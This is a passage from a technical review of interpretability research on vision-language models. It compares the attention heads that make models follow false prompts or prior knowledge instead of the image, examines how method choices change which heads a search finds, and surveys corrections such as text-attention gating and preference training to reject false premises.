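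The choice of method also mattered in other models. In LLaVA-1.5, only 7 of the 20 heads were the same under both rankings. The heads from the second ranking were generally in earlier layers (median 18 instead of 24), and removing them reversed 14.7% of answers instead of 10.5%. A separate run that selected heads and counted reversals differently gave only 1.3%. A list of 20 heads is therefore a sample of the heads involved, and which heads it includes depends on the method used to find them.

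These heads also don't seem to be specific to conflicts, although Ortu and colleagues had concluded that the ones they found were. When Vankadaru and DuTell repeated their tests on pictures that agreed with what the model expected, the crossing depth moved by no more than 6 percentage points in nine models. In the eight models where they also removed the heads, the preference for the image's answer fell by roughly as much as it did in conflicts. The heads seem to be part of how a model normally reads an image, so in a conflict they may supply the image's answer without determining which answer the model gives.

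These results are compatible with those of Lietzow and colleagues, who found heads that support the remembered answer. The two groups were looking for opposite kinds of head, and a model can have both. Even in Emu3, removing the 20 heads left three quarters of image-based answers unchanged, whereas in Lietzow and colleagues' study, removing 8 to 24 heads changed most remembered answers. This fits their view that image-based answers are more robust, although the two studies used different prompts and kinds of ablation.

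There is less support for the idea that stored knowledge has a separate channel. Vankadaru and DuTell looked for one in three LLaVA models. They ran the models without images, identified the 256 main directions in which the state at the answer position varied, and then removed the information along those directions in runs with images. This reversed 21 to 33% of the answers based on stored knowledge and only 4 to 6% of those based on the image. But when they chose the directions from runs with images, removing them reversed nearly as many of the answers based on stored knowledge (19 to 25%), so the same directions seem to carry both stored knowledge and image information.

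Vankadaru and DuTell also tried strengthening the heads by tripling each head's deviation from its average output. In nine models, this recovered the image's answer in 12 to 33% of cases where the model had followed its prior, though there were only 31 to 72 such cases per model. On a second set of pictures, the selected heads outperformed every random group in only five of the nine models, and 3 to 12% of answers that had followed the image no longer did. Components outside the 20 heads must therefore play a large part in deciding these cases.

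### Are any of the heads the same?

Most of these models have separately trained backbones, so their head numbers can't be compared. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B are a possible exception because both use Vicuna. Their 20-head lists share only one head, L23H20. Two random lists of 20 from 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 heads on average, so one match is close to chance.

This doesn't contradict the overlap between Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which share five of their ten highest-scoring heads. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both use Vicuna as their backbone, but the two backbones descend from different weights. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version trained from Llama 2, while InstructBLIP uses an earlier version trained from the original Llama.

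The families are therefore similar mostly in the depth and function of their heads. In most of the models, the heads with the most direct effect on the answer are in the second half of the layers, and some of them write one of the competing answers into the output. The models differ in whether the routing heads shift their attention, how much evidence passes through the question, and how many heads the work is spread across.

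### Does a written falsehood use the same heads?

Vankadaru and DuTell came closest to testing whether these findings extend to false prompts. In a smaller experiment on three LLaVA models, they compared the heads that write the image's answer with the heads that matter when a written premise contradicts the model's prior.

Before running the experiment, the researchers set two conditions for saying that both kinds of conflict use one circuit. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, had to be at least 0.40. The cross-ablation ratio, which measures how far removing the heads for one kind of conflict also affects the other, had to be at least 0.5. None of the three models met the standard, and the researchers classed the outcome as partial.

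The standard for overlap was demanding. If each group has 20 heads, as in the other experiments, two groups would have to share at least 12 to meet it. Sharing 12 heads out of 28 distinct ones gives an index of 0.43, while sharing 11 gives 0.38. Random groups would share less than one head on average, so two groups could fail the test and still overlap far more than expected by chance.

The result is a reason not to assume that heads found with images also handle written claims. It is weaker evidence about prompt-induced hallucination itself, because the written premise contradicted the model's prior rather than a picture. The three models also share an image encoder, so they are a narrow sample of the eleven. None of these studies compared PIH heads with the heads that write the image's answer in the same model.

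## How strong is the evidence that the mechanisms differ?

Removing the PIH heads clearly affects LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro differently, but it is much less certain that the three model families use different mechanisms. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman and colleagues tested only one released checkpoint from each family and removed more heads from two of the models than from the third.

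The contrast with studies of stored knowledge is also hard to interpret. Many PIH heads are in the first layer, while nearly all the decisive heads that Lietzow and colleagues found are in the second half of the network. A single process could produce both results, because the two research teams searched in different places.

### Why one search finds early heads and another finds late ones

Lietzow and colleagues changed heads only at the answer position, so they would have missed a first-layer head that acts at the word "four". They say their claims concern only the late stage of the decision and that they may underestimate components that act earlier in the sequence.

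Vankadaru and DuTell show that a search at the answer position can completely miss early steps. In the first eighth of the layers, copying the grayscale run's states at the image tokens reproduced the whole effect in all eleven models, and copying them at the answer position reproduced none of it. This is expected because the evidence starts at the image tokens and reaches the answer position only in later layers. A number in the prompt also starts at its own token, so a search at the answer position could miss the early steps of its influence too.

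The layers where the selected heads sit also depend on how researchers rank heads. When Vankadaru and DuTell ranked heads by the estimated effect of removing them, instead of by their direct contribution to the answer, the median selected head was 4 to 10 layers earlier in five of the eight architectures. In Llama-3.2, it moved from layer 33 to layer 23 of 40. It did not move in Fuyu and Emu3, and it moved much later in Gemma-3. Both rankings covered only the answer position, so neither could find a head that acts on the question.

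Rudman and colleagues removed heads at every position and let the model write up to 75 tokens. In an answer such as "The image shows two pairs of leggings", the number is the fourth word, so the model chooses it several positions after the end of the prompt. Lietzow and colleagues asked colour questions, which the model answers immediately with one word. The last input token is a sensible place to look for the final step in answering those questions, but it might not be when the model writes a description.

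The two studies also have no model in common. Even if they had used the same method, the difference in depth could come from the models.

### One process with two stages?

The results would be consistent with each other if early heads pass on the prompt's content and late heads select an answer and write it. In the waterlilies example, a first-layer head would prepare the word "four", a middle-layer head such as L11H15 would carry it forward, and late heads would select "three" or "four". This is an inference from separate experiments on different models and different kinds of conflict, and none of these studies tested it.

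One result seems to count against it. Rudman and colleagues' method removes heads at every position, so it can detect late heads, yet none of the top ten heads in any model is in the last third of the layers.

The late computation may be spread over too many heads to find by removing one head at a time. Lietzow and colleagues removed 21 heads together from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 85.5% of the answers that switched did not switch when they removed any one of those heads alone.

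Other parts of a model can also make up for a missing head. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed one attention layer from a language model and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that models also compensate, though incompletely, for the removal of many individual heads in later layers. A ranking based on removing single heads will therefore tend to underrate late heads, which could make the process seem to happen in earlier layers than it does.

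A late head might also write whichever number the earlier layers favour. The model would need that head equally for "three" and "four", so removing it would not correct the count, and the head would score close to zero.

Jiang and colleagues provide the best evidence that late heads also matter for false prompts. The heads they identified as driving hallucinations were mostly in the middle and deep layers.

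### Do the early heads copy the number or help the model read it?

Another possible explanation for the first stage is that the first-layer PIH heads help the model read words in the prompt in general. Removing them would make the prompt's number less distinct, so the model would rely more on the image even if the heads were not dedicated to copying.

The form of ablation makes this plausible. Rudman and colleagues averaged over all the positions of a single input, which removed both the difference between "three" and "four" and anything the head adds to mark the word as a number. An average over many prompts with a number in the same place would have kept that mark. The word's own vector remains in the residual stream, so the model can still use it, but without anything the head adds to mark it as a number.

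Two of the study's results bear on this explanation:

- **Sentence copying:** The models could still repeat sentences such as "There is a chair in the image" after the removal, so they must have been able to read most of the prompt. But every sentence they had to repeat matched the picture, so a model could have recovered the word "chair" by looking. The same applies to the researchers' check that the models still named the right objects in the counting task. Neither test required a model to reproduce a word that the image contradicted.
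- **False colours:** The drop in copied colours rules out a mechanism that handles only numbers, but a head that helps the model read descriptive words would affect both tasks too. Before the removal, every answer in the colour task named a colour. Afterwards, 16% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers and about 10% of the other two models' answers named none. That could happen because the colour word had become indistinct, or because the model could read it but no longer copied it.

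The wrong numbers that remained after the removal could help to decide between the two explanations. If the prompt gives the number as nine and the picture shows five, a model that reads the prompt poorly might answer eight or ten, while one that has only lost the ability to copy should give errors closer to five. Rudman and colleagues report how many answers were wrong, but not how the wrong numbers were distributed.

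### How much can the choice of method change?

Even in one model doing one task, whether a mechanism appears early or late can depend on the method used to find it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mahale searched for circuits of connections between components while varying seven choices in the method, such as the replacement value and the measure of success, and took every option from a published implementation.

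Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Of these circuits, 47.9% were mainly in the early layers, 43.6% in the late layers and 8.5% in the middle layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Some of this disagreement comes from comparing small circuits with large ones. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore did better than chance, but their answers about depth were unreliable. The measure of success affected the results most, and Rudman and colleagues and Lietzow and colleagues used different measures. However, Mahale studied a small text model and used fast approximations to patching, so these percentages may not apply to removing heads from a vision-language model.

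*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives a toy example in which two methods of testing whether a connection belongs to a circuit disagree, though neither is wrong. The example is a tiny transformer built from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's value with zero breaks the program, so by that test the connection belongs to the circuit, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't.

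Miller and colleagues also varied how they tested the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. With the original method, the circuit alone reproduced 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. When the researchers ablated all the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the median rose well above 100%. The score consistently fell when they ablated at every token position instead of only at the positions the circuit left out.

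The choice of example prompts also matters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits in the same text model, and the prompts "Describe the four waterlilies" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" differ in much more than their template.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that a cut-off can turn small differences in scores into different lists of heads. Most of Qwen2-VL's top-ten list could be affected, because the scores below the third head are so close together.

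Lietzow and colleagues repeated their head selection five times for each model, leaving out a different fifth of the examples each time. They recovered exactly the same promoting heads in 19 of 25 runs, and the heads that changed were all close to the cut-off. Their lists are therefore fairly stable for one method and one kind of question. Rudman and colleagues report no similar check.

Different components don't always mean different mechanisms, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues. Two models could process the prompt's number in the same way but use different attention heads, or one could divide the work among more heads.

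### Problems with comparing the three models

Rudman and colleagues removed three heads from Qwen2-VL and ten from each of the other models. With the top three heads removed from each model, the models look much more alike, with between 65% and 72% of false counts corrected. The differences in how the models word their answers might also shrink, but the researchers measured those only after removing different numbers of heads.

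The models were also tested on different pictures, because each model's set included only the pictures it had counted correctly. This probably matters little, because the published accuracy for each count implies that the sets had similar shares of pictures with five or more objects (56% for LLaVA-OneVision, 57% for Qwen2-VL and 60% for Janus-Pro).

Differences in tokenisers and training data are harder to rule out. The study compares digits and words using the probability of a single token. If one tokeniser joins a digit to the space before it and another separates them, that probability doesn't measure quite the same thing in both models. The training captions could also affect whether a model prefers "3" or "three". LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share a backbone, so the study covers only two independently trained language models.

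Compensation could make heads with the same role look different. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when researchers remove the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name, some later heads copy the name more strongly and others suppress it less.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the preference for "four" in each of two models. If the head is removed and other heads make up 2.5 of the loss in the first model and 0.5 in the second, the preference falls by 0.5 in the first and 2.5 in the second. A search would identify the head as important only in the second model, although it does the same job in both.

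How concentrated the mechanism is in a few heads also varies within a model family. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the most influential head switched 41.1% of remembered answers at 3 billion parameters but only 9.4% at 7 billion. In PaliGemma, the figures were 58.7% at 3 billion and 18.1% at 10 billion. Lietzow and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to architecture, but in their results it can be just as large between two sizes of one architecture. Qwen2-VL's apparent reliance on a few specialised heads may therefore not be typical of its family.

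### Does one checkpoint represent a family?

The best evidence on this question comes from Vankadaru and DuTell, who tested how image tokens carry evidence about an unexpected object. Each image token's state is a vector of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 numbers. The researchers averaged these vectors over each image and found the subspace formed by the 256 directions in which the averages varied most between images. They chose the directions using two collections of images and tested them on a third, at three depths between the middle of the network and three quarters of the way through.

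They set three criteria for saying that the subspace carries the image's evidence:

- **A:** Removing the subspace must reverse more image-based answers than removing either of two controls, which were 256 random directions and 256 directions in which the vectors vary little.
- **B:** It must reverse a larger share of image-based answers than of answers based on the model's prior.
- **C:** Replacing the subspace with its average must have at least half the effect of replacing the image tokens' whole states with their average. Doing the same with either control must have less than a fifth of that effect.

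Vankadaru and DuTell tested more than one checkpoint in each of five architectures. In the architecture that connects an image encoder to the language model with a projector, LLaVA-1.5 at two sizes, BakLLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL all passed. The table shows the other four architectures. The "share of full effect" is the quantity in criterion C.

| Model | Image-based answers reversed (%) | Same, random directions (%) | Prior-based answers reversed (%) | Share of full effect | Result |
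|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 29.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 0.67 | passes |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 18.7 | 1.2 | 18.6 | 0.63 | fails B |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 60.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 0.94 | passes |
| LFM2-VL-1.6B | 49.7 | 2.9 | 10.6 | 0.90 | fails C |
| Idefics2-8B | 14.4 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 0.51 | fails C |
| Idefics2-8B-chatty | 24.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.70 | passes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36.7 | 41.9 | 5.0 | 0.71 | fails A |
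| Gemma-3-12B | 30.0 | 47.6 | 7.2 | 0.70 | fails A |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15.3 | 16.1 | 9.9 | 0.28 | fails A and C |

In three of the five architectures, testing a second checkpoint changed the conclusion. The two Idefics2 models share an architecture and size and differ only in their fine-tuning.

Some of these changes depend on where the researchers put the cut-off. LFM2-VL-1.6B fails because one control had 23% of the full effect, and the limit was 20%. Idefics2-8B fails because the confidence interval around 0.51 extends below 0.5, though it passes if the subspace has 384 directions. But the difference between the two Idefics2 models is larger than sampling error would explain, with intervals of 0.47 to 0.57 for Idefics2-8B and 0.68 to 0.73 for the other.

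Gemma-3 is more consistent. It fails criterion A at all three sizes, because removing random directions does at least as much damage as removing the selected ones. Some differences therefore seem to be characteristic of a model family, but it takes several checkpoints to identify them.

The depth at which evidence from the image reaches the answer position also varies within model families. It is 55% of the way through InstructBLIP-7B and 45% of the way through InstructBLIP-13B. This 10-point gap is about half the range across the eleven main models.

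These tests show that a difference between two models may not reflect a difference between their families, which weakens any conclusion about the LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus families that rests on one checkpoint of each. None of the tests involved a false prompt, so they don't measure how much PIH heads vary between checkpoints.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest test would be to run both searches on the same model with the same false prompts. In Qwen2-VL, researchers could remove L0H3 only at the word "four", then only at the other prompt positions, and then only where the model writes its answer. If the head passes on the prompt's number, removing it at "four" should account for most of the effect.

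Activation patching could show whether the head's output identifies the specific number in the prompt. Researchers would show the model an image of three waterlilies and ask it to describe four in one run and five in another. They would then copy the head's output at the number word from the second run into the first. If the output identifies the number, the model should become more likely to say five. If the output only marks the word as a number, it should be much the same in both runs, and copying it should have little effect. Asking the model to repeat "There are four waterlilies" when given the same image would show whether it can still read and copy a number that the image contradicts.

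To test the two-stage reading, researchers could remove the early heads, save the late heads' outputs, and insert those outputs into a normal run. If the answer changes from four to three, the early heads act at least partly through the late ones. Researchers could also remove the early heads while holding the late heads' outputs at their normal values. If the two-stage reading is right, the answer should remain four.

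Lietzow and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of question with both kinds of picture, to separate heads that handle conflicts from heads that only respond to the wording. For counting, the prompt could say three or four, and the picture could show three or four. Let E(p, v) be how much removing a head lowers the model's preference for "four" over "three" when the prompt says p and the picture shows v. The quantity of interest is

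I = [E(4, 3) − E(3, 3)] − [E(4, 4) − E(3, 4)]

If I is close to zero, the head changes the effect of the prompt's number on the answer by the same amount whatever the picture shows. A large I means that amount depends on the picture, as it would if the head mattered especially when the prompt and picture conflict.

A fair comparison between families would need several checkpoints of each model, the same pictures for all of them, and either equal numbers of heads or enough heads to correct the same share of answers. It should also measure the effects on new pictures. If the wording of the answers then differed as much between two checkpoints of Qwen2-VL as between Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, the differences Rudman and colleagues found would not be evidence that the families differ.

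## Does a correction for one model work in another?

Researchers can use training examples made with one model to teach another to reject false premises, but they have to locate the relevant attention heads again in each new backbone. Removing the PIH heads is a component-level correction. The list of heads can't be reused in a separately trained backbone, because heads with the same number don't correspond to each other. Other corrections change a model's training or how it chooses its next word. These don't target particular components, so researchers can apply them to a new model without knowing how it works internally.

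### Finding the heads behind invented objects

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that make a model mention objects that aren't in the picture. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B and repeated the analysis on MiniGPT-4, another open model of similar size. They asked for a detailed description of each of 1,500 COCO photographs and used the dataset's labels to identify the invented objects. Then they set the heads' outputs to zero one at a time and measured how far the probability of each object word fell.

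Some heads support object words in general, so the researchers scored each head by a difference:

I = I_invented − I_real

If removing a head lowers the probability of invented objects by 0.010 on average and that of real objects by 0.002, the head scores 0.008. The highest-scoring heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B were in the middle and deeper layers and gave 4.75 times as much attention to text as to the image. The top head attended to text in much the same way in Vicuna, the backbone before any training on images. This fits the view that such heads come from the language model, although they are far from the first layer, where many PIH heads are.

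Yang and colleagues then tried two corrections. The first acts while the model writes. If one of LLaVA's 20 selected heads gives more than 40% of its attention to text, the correction sets that head's text attention to zero for the current word. The second retrains 30 heads and the model's output layer, with a penalty for attending to text. It took 200 training steps and less than 3% of the computation used in LLaVA's original training on image instructions.

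The table shows the percentage of descriptions that contained at least one invented object. The researchers reported the second correction only for the first two models.

| Model | Before | Text attention cut | Heads retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 40.6 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6 | 38.8 | |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 28.4 | 22.6 | |
| Chameleon-30B | 38.0 | 34.8 | |
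| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 23.2 | 20.4 | |

The procedure helped in every model, but the researchers had to score the heads again in each one, and the gains varied widely. Cutting text attention removed 43% of the faulty descriptions in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they had studied most closely, but only 8% in Chameleon-30B.

Retraining the selected heads worked much better than retraining 30 random heads or the whole model, both of which left LLaVA-1.5-7B slightly worse than before. Cutting text attention slightly lowered the quality of the descriptions, which human raters scored at 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the originals. It is also incompatible with a common technique for computing attention faster. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet rose from 31.4 to 34.3, so there was no sign of wider damage.

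None of these tests was designed around false premises. The request to describe the image in detail makes no claim about the image, and much of the text that misled the models was text they had already generated. Reducing attention to text might weaken the influence of a false number in the user's request, such as "four", but it would also weaken the influence of everything true in the request.

### Separating image from text within a head

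A head's output is a weighted mixture of what it finds at other positions, so it divides exactly into a part from image tokens and a part from text tokens. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, used this to reduce only the text part. They gave each part a multiplier, or gate, which is normally 1:

O = g_v · O_v + g_t · O_t

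Here O is the head's output, O_v its image part and O_t its text part. The effect of each part is the change in a score ℓ when its gate goes from 1 to 0:

Δ_v = ℓ(1, 1) − ℓ(0, 1)

Δ_t = ℓ(1, 1) − ℓ(1, 0)

Each bracket gives the image gate, then the text gate. For a yes-or-no question, ℓ is log p(yes) − log p(no). For a description, ℓ is the log probability of the model's next word.

Suppose a model is about to say yes when asked about a baseball cap that isn't in the image, with ℓ = 1.0. Removing only one head's image part would raise ℓ to 1.3, while removing only its text part would lower ℓ to 0.4. Then Δ_v is −0.3 and Δ_t is 0.6, so the image part pushes the model towards no and the text part pushes it towards yes.

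The correction has four steps, which it repeats for every word:

1. It estimates both effects for the heads in a chosen range of layers, using one gradient calculation instead of a separate run for each head.
2. It keeps the heads whose two effects have opposite signs.
3. It ranks these by |Δ_v| / (|Δ_v| + |Δ_t|), which is 0.33 in the example, and selects those with the lowest values. These rely most on text.
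4. It multiplies the text part of each selected head by a number between 0 and 0.5 if the text raises ℓ and the image lowers it, or between 0.5 and 1 in the opposite case. The image part stays the same.

Cheng and colleagues compared the estimates with exact calculations on 50 POPE questions. The estimates had the right sign for both parts in 86.7% of cases.

The method selects heads again for every word, so it doesn't need a fixed list of heads for each model. The researchers still tuned the number of heads, the strength of the correction and the range of layers. On one version of POPE, the correction worked best in layers 8 to 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and layers 10 to 24 of Qwen-VL-Chat. Their search over layer ranges started at layer 5, so it didn't cover the first layer.

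The method raised average accuracy on POPE by 4 to 7 percentage points in six LLaVA and Qwen models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. It also reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 52.8% to 34.2% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.2% to 32.4% in Qwen-VL-Chat, but generating each word took 2.27 times as long. The method can also discourage reasonable guesses when the image is unclear, and it can't help when both parts of a head support the same wrong answer. For example, if a model perceives a pink banana as yellow, the method has no conflict to detect.

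Cheng and colleagues did not run a dedicated test of false premises either. One of their benchmarks, MMHal-Bench, includes a category for adversarial objects, but the whole benchmark has only 96 questions across eight categories.

Reducing attention to text could work less well in some other model families, because text tokens can carry evidence from the image by the middle layers. Vankadaru and DuTell found that the question tokens carry much more of this evidence in Gemma-3 than in LLaVA-1.5. Reducing text attention in Gemma-3 might therefore remove much more of the evidence that the correction is meant to protect. Neither of the two studies of this correction tested Gemma-3.

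### One procedure, several families

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a single method to several model families. The method shifts a model's internal states as the model runs. The share of descriptions with invented objects fell by 2.0 percentage points in InternVL3, 4.2 in Qwen2.5-VL, 4.7 in Idefics3 and 9.8 in Mantis.

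*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that, even within the same model, a correction can work well on one benchmark and poorly on another. The researchers located the relevant pathways with POPE questions, then tested the correction on all three versions of POPE and on three types of hallucination in the AMBER benchmark. In Llama-3.2-Vision, hallucinations fell in all six tests. In InternVL3-14B, they fell by 29 to 68% on POPE, but the benefit carried over only weakly to AMBER. The paper links Llama's result to its cross-attention layers, but the two models differ in many other ways.

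### Does reducing invented objects also help with false premises?

A model can learn to invent far fewer objects in its descriptions and still accept nearly every false premise. Khayatan and colleagues tested SENTINEL, an earlier training method that targets object hallucination one sentence at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, SENTINEL cut the share of descriptions with invented objects from 53% to 9%. On HalluScope, the model rejected 4.8% of false premises after this training, down from 5.9%.

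They also tested visual contrastive decoding, which changes only how a model chooses its words. It runs the model on the original image and on a distorted copy, then lowers the score of words that remain likely with the copy:

z = (1 + α) · z_original − α · z_distorted

Here z_original and z_distorted are a word's scores in the two runs, and α sets the strength of the correction. In principle, this should make the model less likely to invent a logo, since it can name one without seeing the picture clearly. But the share of false premises the model rejected rose only from 5.9% to 7.7% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 58.0% to 58.4% in Qwen2-VL-7B.

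The gains from the two head-level methods on general object hallucination are therefore little evidence that they would help with false premises.

### Training a model to reject false premises

Khayatan and colleagues developed a training method, HalluVL-DPO, specifically for this problem. It shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. They built the pairs as follows:

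1. **Pictures.** GPT-5 mini rewrote about 30,000 web captions as instructions for an image generator and listed objects that should and should not appear. Stable Diffusion 3 produced the pictures, and Grounding DINO checked which objects were there. About 27,000 pictures remained.
2. **Questions.** Some questions ask about a property of an object that is present, and others about a property of one that is absent. The rest ask whether an object is there or request a description.
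3. **Answers.** The model writes most of the answers itself, with hints in the prompt. If a question assumes that a picture shows high heels when it doesn't, a hint that there are none produces the preferred answer. The model's answer without the hint becomes the rejected one. If the object is present, a false hint produces the rejected answer, so the method uses the model's weakness for false prompts to create its training examples.
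4. **Weights.** GPT-5 mini compares the two answers. A pair gets weight 1 if they mean nearly the same thing, 2 if they mention the same objects but differ in details, and 3 if one mentions an object that the other doesn't.

The researchers trained each model on 20,000 of these samples. About a sixth were questions with false premises.

The training minimises a weighted form of direct preference optimisation, a standard method for learning from pairs of answers:

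Loss = −average of { w · log σ[β(r₊ − r₋)] }

r₊ = log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)]

r₋ = log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)]

Here x is the image and question, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, so r₊ and r₋ measure how far training has changed each answer's probability. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to these changes, and w is the pair's weight.

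At the start, r₊ and r₋ are both 0, and a pair with weight 1 has a loss of 0.69. If training raises r₊ to 2 and lowers r₋ to −3, the preferred answer becomes about 7 times as likely as before and the rejected one about one-twentieth as likely. The loss falls to 0.47. A weight of 3 triples the loss and the pair's influence on training. The researchers also divided each weight by the average for that type of question, so that types with high weights wouldn't dominate training.

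They trained only a small set of added weights in the language model, which took up to six hours on one graphics processor.

### Gains and costs

The table shows results before and after training with the weighted loss. CP-Bench is an existing benchmark with 750 questions based on a true premise and 750 based on a false one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on answers generated by Qwen2-VL-7B, while the other two models were trained on their own answers.

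| Measure (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises rejected, HalluScope | 5.9 → 84.7 | 58.0 → 82.8 | 64.4 → 75.3 |
| Present objects recognised, HalluScope | 94.9 → 84.3 | 93.3 → 92.0 | 94.1 → 93.9 |
| False premises rejected, CP-Bench | 0.5 → 73.5 | 19.2 → 75.0 | 28.8 → 52.4 |
| True premises accepted, CP-Bench | 100 → 72.4 | 88.0 → 69.6 | 81.8 → 75.9 |

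Lenient scoring is unlikely to explain the gains, because all three models improved on both HalluScope and CP-Bench. HalluScope's judge counts an ambiguous answer as rejecting the premise, while CP-Bench's judge counts an answer as accepting it unless the model denies that the object is present or declines to answer.

The training made the models less likely to accept true premises. Afterwards, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B accepted fewer than three quarters of the true premises in CP-Bench. But the gains on false premises outweighed these losses. With false and true premises weighted equally, overall accuracy rose from 50% to 73% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 54% to 72% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 55% to 64% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA originally scored 100% on true premises because it accepted almost every premise, including false ones.

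Khayatan and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile when a false claim about an object is more harmful than a missed object. They also say that stronger models lose very little. The recognition results for Qwen2-VL-7B support this, but its acceptance of true premises fell by 18 points.

The weights improved the rejection of false premises on HalluScope by a modest 1 to 3 points over the unweighted loss. They matter more for setting how cautious the model is. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 81% of false premises and recognised 75% of present objects after training on 9,000 pairs with weight 3. After training on 9,000 pairs with weight 2, it rejected 64% of false premises and recognised 88% of present objects.

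On MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 38.0 to 35.6, while Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 64.6 to 66.9.

### Training data made by another model

When Khayatan and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on answers written by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate at which it rejected false premises rose from 58% to 72%. Training it on its own answers had raised the rate to 83%, so LLaVA's answers produced more than half of that gain, even though the two models come from different families and have different backbones. Average recognition of present and absent objects fell only from 93% to 91%. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on Qwen2-VL's answers also helped it reject false premises, but lowered its recognition score.

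Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Qwen2-VL's answers raised its score from 64.4% to 75.3%. The researchers did not test training it on its own answers, so it is unknown how much more it would have gained from them.

The same training data can correct two models even if they do not share an internal mechanism. The data specify which answer is better but not which part of the model should change, so training adjusts whatever weights make the preferred answer more likely. In one model, this might weaken an early head that carries the false word, and in another it might strengthen a late head that favours the image. Both models would then reject the prompt's false premise.

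For the same reason, the smaller gain from borrowed data doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. Khayatan and colleagues suggest that preference data work best when they resemble what the model would write, which could explain the smaller gain. To find out what the training changes, researchers could repeat the search for PIH heads in a trained model. If removing L0H3 from the original Qwen2-VL corrected many answers but copying L0H3's output from the trained model into the original corrected none, the training must have worked mainly through other components.

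### Have researchers tried one model's heads in another?

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* removes from each model only heads identified in that model. Removing heads chosen for false counts also affects false colours, but this is transfer between tasks within one model.

The simplest test not yet run is to remove the heads in LLaVA-OneVision that correspond to Qwen2-VL's three PIH heads, since the two models have the same backbone. This would probably work, because all three are among LLaVA-OneVision's top four heads, and removing its top three together corrected most of its false counts.

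The reverse test, removing LLaVA-OneVision's top ten heads from Qwen2-VL, would be more informative. Removing Qwen2-VL's own top ten corrected almost none of its answers, and only five of those heads are also in LLaVA-OneVision's top ten. If Qwen2-VL did well without LLaVA-OneVision's ten, the damage must depend on which heads are removed, not just how many. Neither test makes sense for Janus-Pro, because its backbone has a separate origin.

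Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, transferred an internal correction between model families, using vectors rather than a list of heads. Their method makes a single adjustment to the keys and values that a model stores for the image and the prompt, before the model starts to write. For the image, they found the direction of the adjustment by comparing pictures of only an object with pictures of only its background.

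They then swapped the resulting vectors between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, which was possible because the stored keys and values have the same dimensions in both models. On POPE questions about objects that often appear together, the swapped vectors raised the score by only 0.13 points in one model and 1.21 in the other.

This result is also weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. The two backbones, Vicuna and Qwen-7B, were trained separately, so the same entry in a vector can represent different things in each. A vector could therefore fail to transfer even if both models handled the conflict in the same way. A fairer test would be to learn a mapping from one model's vectors to the other's, using ordinary images and text, and then apply the converted correction to prompts with false premises.
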